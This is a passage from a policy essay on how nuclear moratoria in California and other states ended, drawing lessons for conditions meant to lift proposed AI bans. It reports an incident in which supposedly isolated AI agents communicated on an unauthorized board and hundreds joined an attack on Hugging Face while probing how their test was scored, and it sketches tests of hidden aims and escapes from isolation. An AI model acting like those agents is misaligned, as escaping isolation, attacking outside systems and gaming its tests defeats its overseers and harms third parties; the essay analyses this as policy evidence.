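The 2023 letter is the clearest case. Alexander says the organizers of the debate found nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter asking for it. He calls the pause a compromise that nobody really supported. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. That limit was far above GPT-4, so the statement in effect accepted the models that the institute had once wanted to stop.

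That is a change in the right direction, but the institute did not say in its new statement that its earlier limit had been too low. The Union of Concerned Scientists was also reluctant to call its acceptance of existing reactors a change. The signatories have a partial defence, because in the letter they asked for time to prepare and did not predict that the next model would cause a disaster. David Manheim, a supporter of regulation who took part in the debate, was surprised that a fair number of people wanted to go back to systems weaker than GPT-4 for safety reasons, a position that years of wide use have made much harder to defend.

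An experiment published in February 2026 should have reduced AI safety groups' fear that chatbots will help amateurs make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5% of those who could use AI models and the internet completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who could use only the internet.

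The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the data are consistent with either no benefit from AI or a large one. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The study also used models from mid-2025, and companies had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared.

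No prominent safety group seems to have changed its recommendations because of this trial, and it would be unfair to demand that when the results are so uncertain. But a group could dismiss every reassuring study this way, because careful trials take months and newer models come out in the meantime. It would be fairer to repeat the trial with each generation of models and give a second or third null result more weight than the first. The researchers deserve credit for publishing a result that gave their field less reason for alarm.

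The groups responded much more strongly to the OpenAI incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full-blown version of what safety researchers fear (Tidy, 2026, *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over*). Amodei cited recent AI cyberattacks when he called for slower progress, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause.

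METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, which is much less frightening than if they had been seeking power over people. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in as a second investigator. Stan puts the grant at $36 million and Manifund at more than $70 million over two years. Investigators who depend on such money have some reason to find danger, but OpenAI itself confirmed the break-in.

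So far, AI safety groups have responded faster to bad news than to good news, as the Sierra Club did in the 1970s. This is only weak evidence of bias, because a real attack is stronger evidence than an inconclusive trial of old models. Manheim thought that most of the people who were pessimistic about alignment were open to evidence that particular systems are safe. He also wrote that other participants had changed his mind on several points, though these concerned how a pause would work rather than how dangerous AI is.

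In 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, made the more painful admission that its main research programme had largely failed. It concluded that the problem was harder than it had hoped, and later began campaigning for a halt. Although the institute was willing to admit failure, it has not yet shown that it is willing to become less afraid.

### Having an interest and being wrong

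People who stand to gain from a claim can still be right. The Union of Concerned Scientists had a reputation to build when it attacked the AEC's claims about emergency cooling in 1971, and the tests supported its doubts. The nuclear industry had reactors to sell when it said, correctly, that coal was more dangerous. An interest of this kind is a reason to check the claim itself more carefully.

Nearly everyone in the dispute over AI has an interest in its outcome. Andreessen would lose money from a ban, some safety researchers would lose their work if the danger passed, and Amodei might gain from rules that his competitors find harder to follow. Readers who discount only the side they dislike will keep the view they started with. Statements and actions that go against a person's interest deserve more weight, such as donations by OpenAI employees to the side their leaders oppose, or a safety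 researcher's report that AI gave novices little help.

The sixth premise is therefore weakest about money, because AI safety groups depend less on frightening the public and many of their donors would profit from AI's success. It is stronger about identity, at least for groups like PauseAI that exist to demand a halt. The lack of evidence under a ban is a bigger problem than either, and it would arise even if nobody acted from self-interest. The Sierra Club mostly chose not to look at decades of reactor data, but the people maintaining a worldwide AI ban might have very little new data to look at, even if they were willing to change their minds.

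## Restrictions meant to end when a condition is met

In 1976 California barred new nuclear reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Fifty years later the government hasn't approved one, and the law is still in force. Like the halt that campaigners demanded in 1971, the law is a conditional moratorium. Several proposals to restrict AI take the same form, so California's experience gives some idea of how an AI restriction might end or fail to end.

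The finding or event that is supposed to end a restriction is its lifting condition. Four questions bring out most of what can go wrong with one:

1. Who decides that the condition is met?
2. What evidence counts?
3. Can people who favour the restriction block the condition?
4. What happens if nobody acts?

Who can block the end of a restriction matters most when a group has come to depend on it. What happens if no one acts matters because legislatures leave most laws unchanged most of the time. The Sierra Club's 1974 resolution set four conditions but named no one to judge whether they had been met, and it left nearly all of these questions open.

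### California's law of 1976

The law was a compromise. Campaigners had put a much stricter measure, Proposition 15, on the ballot for 8 June 1976. According to *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), it would have required the state's nuclear plants to cut their output in stages and close by June 1987 unless two conditions were met. Congress had to remove the $560 million limit on liability for a nuclear accident. Two-thirds of the legislature also had to find that tests "in actual operation" showed reactor safety systems worked, and that waste would not escape through earthquakes, theft, war or "governmental or social instabilities".

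Just over a third of the legislators could therefore have closed every plant by withholding their votes, and Congress could have done so by taking no action.

Six days before the vote on Proposition 15, the legislature passed three milder bills that would take effect only if it failed. The bills may have persuaded undecided voters that the stricter measure was premature. Opponents also had $7 million to spend, while supporters had $1 million. Voters rejected the proposition by 67.5% to 32.5%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*.

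The most important of the three bills is still in force. California Legislature's *AB65* (2022), a failed attempt to repeal it, reproduces its wording. Before the state's Energy Commission can approve a new nuclear plant, it must find that the federal government has approved "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The commission reports this finding to the legislature, and either house has 100 legislative days to reject it by majority vote. If the commission repeats its finding after a rejection, only a new statute passed by both houses can block the finding. A companion provision sets a similar condition for plants that need their used fuel reprocessed. Reactors that already existed or were well under way, including Diablo Canyon, are exempt.

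This condition for lifting the restriction is reasonable compared with Proposition 15's. It assigns the decision to the commission, whose finding takes effect unless elected politicians object. It requires modest evidence, because no disposal site has to be ready when the commission makes its finding. But the approval must come from the federal government, so Finland's repository doesn't count.

The weakness of the 1976 law is that the commission may never be able to make a finding. Opponents of reactors need a majority in at least one house of the legislature to reject a finding, but they can also fight any federal disposal project that would make a finding possible. If the federal government does nothing, the ban continues indefinitely, and the law never required anyone to review it.

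### The Supreme Court's ruling

PG&E and Southern California Edison challenged the law in 1978, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. A district court agreed, and found that the companies would revive their plans for more reactors if the law were struck down. An appeals court reversed the ruling, and in April 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for the state.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983) said that a state may ban reactors for economic reasons, but not because it considers them unsafe. It accepted California's claim that its reasons were economic. Used fuel was accumulating in pools meant for short-term storage, and a government study warned that some reactors might have to close by the mid-1990s if the pools filled up. Nobody could estimate the cost of disposal until the government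 had chosen a method. The appeals court had said that California was concerned "not with the adequacy of the method, but rather with its existence". The Supreme Court declined to investigate whether the legislators' real motive was economic.

Evidence that reactors are safe therefore can't legally end the ban. Evidence about the economic problem hasn't ended it either. Utilities later moved much of their older fuel into dry casks, which removed most of the risk that full pools would force reactors to close. But casks only store the fuel, and the law requires a way to dispose of it. Costs are also still uncertain, since the federal government has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect their fuel.

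Congress could have ended the ban. In 1982 the Senate voted for a clause declaring that a new nuclear waste law satisfied conditions like California's. The House removed the clause after witnesses urged it not to interfere with the case. Supporters of the ban had reason to object to the clause, because it would have declared the waste problem solved before anyone had even chosen a site for a repository.

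### Yucca Mountain

Under the 1982 waste law, the government was supposed to start taking used fuel from power plants by 1998. In 1987 Congress told the Energy Department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site for a permanent repository. The department applied for a licence in June 2008 but moved to withdraw it in March 2010, according to GAO's *Commercial Nuclear Waste* (2011).

Nevada was the project's most powerful opponent. Its senator Harry Reid was Senate majority leader, and Barack Obama had promised to stop the project when he ran for president. Environmental groups opposed it too. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), the Sierra Club and more than 200 other organizations petitioned the Energy Department to disqualify the site, according to NIRS's *Nation's Environmental Groups Agree*. When Nevada's governor vetoed the project in April 2002, Public Citizen's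 *Groups Praise Nevada's Veto of Dangerous Nuclear Dump* (2002) reported that the Sierra Club, the NRDC and Friends of the Earth praised him and urged Congress to uphold the veto, but Congress overrode it that summer.

The groups had serious technical objections. Public Citizen's *Testimony Committee on Energy and Commerce* argued that radiation doses from the site might not peak for 100,000 to 200,000 years, long after the 10,000 years covered by the government's safety standard. In 2004 a federal court ruled that the 10,000-year period conflicted with scientific advice Congress had told the government to follow, and the government later extended it to a million years.

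However, the project did not end because of these objections. Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium* reports that the GAO concluded the Obama administration had abandoned it for political rather than technical reasons. NRC staff finished their review in January 2015 and found that the design met the safety requirements, although the government had not secured the necessary land and water rights. The NRC never held the full hearings, so it never decided whether to license the site.

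The Sierra Club was therefore defending a ban that would end when the government had an approved disposal method, while opposing the only site the government was allowed to pursue. This doesn't prove bad faith, because someone can want a safe repository and still think this site was badly chosen. Many of the groups asked for stronger storage at the reactors while the government looked for something better, which was a sensible precaution but could never have met California's condition. Nevada would probably have fought the site just as hard without them. Still, supporters of a ban who can help keep its condition unmet are rewarded with a longer ban, whether their objections are sincere or tactical.

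### AB 2647 and the defenders' reply

Between 2007 and early April 2026, members of the California Assembly proposed seven bills to repeal the ban or exempt some reactors from it. The narrowest would have exempted only microreactors. All seven failed or died in the same 14-member committee, according to the Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *AB 2647* (2026).

Lisa Calderon, a Democrat, introduced AB 2647 in February 2026 to exempt any reactor design that the NRC had licensed since 2005. *Q&A* (von Kaenel, 2026) reports that Ryan Pickering, a solar developer who had become a nuclear power advocate, helped write the bill and that members of both parties sponsored it. Construction unions, the parent company of Southern California Edison and the Breakthrough Institute supported it. Its opponents included the Sierra Club's California branch, the Union of Concerned Scientists, Mothers for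 Peace and TURN, which represents electricity customers.

The NRDC isn't on the committee's list of opponents. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate for the NRDC the agreement to close Diablo Canyon, told Insurance Journal that lifting the ban would probably change little, because no California power company had "the slightest interest" in building more reactors.

On 16 April, four days before the committee was due to consider the bill, Calderon replaced the exemption with an order for a study. Christie's Sierra Club article *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) attributes the change to the defeat of the microreactor bill earlier that month. The committee approved the new version by 11 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy, *AB 2647*, 2026).

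The Sierra Club's California branch and Mothers for Peace also opposed the study. They and their allies said the deadline was too short and the questions favoured nuclear power. Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026) agreed that the deadline was too short and recommended adding the cost of keeping used fuel secure to the study. The Union of Concerned Scientists is not on that committee's list of opponents, although it had opposed the exemption. Christie complained that the bill called for the study to cover how reactors might help the grid but not how they might harm it. That exaggerates the bias, because the study would also cover costs, waste, health effects and how nuclear power compared with other sources.

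Opposing a study is harder to justify than opposing an exemption. A biased study can mislead people, but a group that says a ban depends on unsolved problems should want to know how far those problems have been solved. According to Calderon, state agencies had left new reactors out of their 2021 models of a clean electricity system because of the ban. The ban had therefore discouraged some of the research that could have shown whether it was worth keeping. This is a much milder version of the missing-evidence problem under an AI ban.

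The Assembly approved the final bill by 71 votes to 1, and Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The ban remains, but under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), the Energy Commission must finish the study by 1 January 2028, include the security costs and recommend changes to the ban.

Defenders of the ban reply that the waste problem is still unsolved. Haakon Williams, director of the nuclear watchdog group Committee to Bridge the Gap, said in a statement quoted by Davis Vanguard (2026) that the country was "hardly any closer" to a solution than in 1976. Used fuel still sits at San Onofre and Humboldt Bay, where the reactors shut down years ago. New reactor designs would also produce waste, so calling the law outdated doesn't answer the defenders' point.

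They are right on the law's own terms. Many advocates of repeal don't dispute this, and argue instead that the state needs more electricity. Calderon says in *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (Governor of California, 2026) that California "made a choice based on the technologies and needs of that era".

It is less clear that the defenders would accept new reactors if a repository opened tomorrow. Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* also cites weaker federal oversight, military attacks on nuclear sites and the cost of the Vogtle plant. These may be good reasons to oppose new reactors, but none is part of the condition for lifting the moratorium. Even with a repository, the Sierra Club's national policy would require it to oppose new reactors over reactor safety and weapons. Most supporters of repeal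 would want new reactors even if the government never found a repository.

### How other states ended their bans

Illinois banned new reactors in the late 1980s, with almost the same condition for lifting the ban. A state agency had to find that the federal government had approved "a demonstrable technology or means" of disposing of high-level waste, according to Illinois General Assembly's *Nuclear Moratorium Repeal* (2025), a bill that stalled. Governor J. B. Pritzker had vetoed an earlier repeal in August 2023 because he thought large reactors would cost customers too much, though he soon allowed small ones. On 8 January 2026 he signed a broad energy law that also lifted the ban on large reactors, as Nuclear News' *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026) reports. Nobody had found that the waste condition was met, and Pritzker's explanation was that the state needed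 more electricity at lower prices.

In April 2026, New Jersey replaced its condition for approving new nuclear plants because plants could not meet it. Since the 1970s, state law had required them to have a waste disposal method approved by the NRC, which had never approved one. The new law, signed by Governor Mikie Sherrill, lets the state's environmental commissioner approve a plant "based on safe, [Nuclear Regulatory Commission]–compliant waste storage", according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). Sherrill supported the change by citing 40 years of safe storage in casks, but did not say that plants had met the old requirement.

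Six states have fully repealed their bans since 2016: Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana, West Virginia, Illinois and New Jersey. Kentucky also stopped requiring plans for permanent disposal, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* (2026). Montana had required voters to approve each new plant, but its legislature repealed that requirement in 2021 without a public vote.

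No state ban appears to have ended because its condition was met. Bans that required an approved way to dispose of commercial waste could not have ended this way, because the federal government has never approved one. Legislators instead ended bans by dropping or rewriting the condition, usually after several decades.

Elected politicians removed these bans when they wanted to, which suggests that such bans need not be permanent. The conditions do not seem to have worked as designed, since the bans ended when demand for electricity and opinions about nuclear power changed, while the waste problem stayed much the same. Some New York legislators now want a new halt, but the one proposed by Kevin Parker, who chairs the state senate's energy committee, would last only two years.

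### The lifting conditions in AI proposals

The best-known condition for lifting a proposed restriction on AI is in a statement the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree, or how many of them must agree, so a respected minority could keep the condition unmet for a long time. Scientists still disagree about the effects of very small doses of radiation after studying them for generations, and superintelligence does not yet exist to be studied.

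Public support is easier to measure, but it can change without new evidence about safety. If the law had required 60% support for nuclear power in Gallup's polls, regulators would have had to allow reactors in 2010, forbid them in 2016 and later allow them again, though reactors had hardly changed. People are entitled to a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence, but their consent can't show that it is safe.

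The statement's organizers wanted a text short enough for many people to sign, and a government could add the missing details, so it would be unfair to judge the statement as a finished law. Leaving those details out of a draft treaty is harder to justify.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit the computing power used to train AI. A treaty body would monitor compliance and could revise the limits, so it is clearer who would decide. But the restrictions would last "until AI development can proceed without these risks", which include loss of control over AI, misuse, and conflict between countries. Like the Sierra Club's condition on nuclear weapons, this condition can't be met by a technical result alone, because no technical result could remove the danger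 of misuse or war.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the British campaign group ControlAI, instead aims to prevent superintelligence for a fixed period of 20 years while countries build institutions to control it. A fixed period is easy to understand and hard for supporters of a ban to extend unnoticed, but evidence may arrive much sooner or later than 20 years.

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data center construction, which they presented as a pause until national safeguards were in place. Congress would have to agree on those safeguards, so the pause would last until it did, even if AI turned out to be safer than people feared.

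Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, says that the coalition behind such a pause includes people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, as well as people worried about catastrophe. He argues that this last group would have the least influence over the details. He is writing about how a pause would begin, but his argument applies equally to how it would end. A safety result would satisfy only part of the coalition, just as a repository would satisfy only some of those who defend California's ban. Leicht also fears that a pause in the United States alone would move AI development abroad. If it did, the original safeguards might no longer address the main danger by the time Congress agreed on them.

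On 30 November 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested something closer to a series of gates. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Each limit would stay in place by default. The difficulty is who would judge the safeguards, because companies that agreed among themselves would be deciding whether to let themselves continue. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated reactors.

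They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. A company could then stay below the agreed limit while its models became more dangerous. Anthropic is a competitor, but it published its own figures and offered to work on the idea. In any case, perplexity could only show when a model had reached a limit. Separate tests would have to show whether the safeguards were adequate, and the results would be much more credible if an outsider judged them.

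### One restriction in three wordings

Suppose a government forbids companies to train general AI more capable than the best models of 2026, starting in January 2027. The ban could last until developers prove that stronger systems are safe, or until a named independent body certifies that those systems have passed stated tests. It could also expire every three years unless the legislature renews it.

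Suppose also that the tests have two parts. In the first, researchers hide an unwanted aim in each of 100 test models, and auditors must find at least 95 of the aims. In the second, a few licensed laboratories must run stronger systems in isolation for two years without an escape. In 2027 the auditors find 80 aims.

In the encouraging case, they find 98 by 2032 and no system has escaped. In the worrying case, one system has escaped and they find only 60, because newer models hide their aims better.

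| Wording | Evidence improves | Evidence worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Until proved safe | Ban stays, since the auditors still missed two aims | Ban stays |
| Until a named body certifies the tests | Ban ends | Ban stays |
| Expires unless renewed | Ban ends, unless legislators renew it out of habit | Ban ends, unless legislators vote to renew it |

The first wording protects people only while the law survives, even though it looks the most cautious. Nobody can meet its demand for proof, so the ban could last too long, and those who lose patience will try to repeal it. Illinois dropped its waste condition without replacing it. If a legislature did the same with AI, perhaps during a recession or an arms race, the ban could end too early and companies could start training stronger systems without passing any test.

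Certification follows the evidence best in both cases, provided the tests measure the right thing. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous systems pass 10% of the time and safe ones 90%. Of 100 such systems, 2 of the 20 dangerous ones and 72 of the 80 safe ones would pass, so a system that passed would still have a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. If a company could retrain a dangerous system and test it again, with the same odds each time, the system would have a 34% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. The rules would have to limit repeated attempts or make the tests harder each time.

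Both sides would also put pressure on the certifying body. Supporters of the ban could deny it money or leave its seats empty, and AI companies could press for lenient members. It would need the power to change its tests, because future models might learn to recognize old ones. But a body that favoured the ban could use that power to raise the standard whenever a system came close to passing. It could reduce this danger by publishing its reasons for each change and applying new standards only to later applications. Leicht thinks the market for independent assessment of AI is only beginning to develop, so the government might first have to create a body able to do the work.

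The expiring ban's great advantage over California's law is that its supporters have to make their case again every three years. But the ban could lapse while AI is still dangerous, if the legislature is deadlocked or AI companies lobby well enough. If the danger lasts for more than 12 years and each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, the ban has only a 41% chance of surviving all four votes.

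Renewing a temporary measure can also become routine. In 1957, Congress passed a ten-year limit on the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. It has extended the limit repeatedly, most recently until 2065. This protection has lasted far longer than many states' bans on new reactors.

A government could combine certification with an expiry date. The certifying body would publish its test results before each deadline. A clear failure would extend the ban for one year while the legislature debated it, and a clear pass would end the ban unless the legislature voted to keep it. California's law works partly like this, since the Energy Commission's finding takes effect unless legislators object, but the law sets no deadline for the commission to make a finding.

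Even with a well-designed combination, the government would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A 2.7% chance of danger might be tolerable if the likely harm were a serious but limited accident. If the harm were human extinction, someone who accepted the arithmetic for a ten-year ban would still want to keep the ban as long as it removed more than about a twentieth of the remaining risk. Experts can estimate the probability, but the legislature should write the acceptable level into the law before the first results arrive, when neither side knows whether that level will favour keeping the restriction or ending it.
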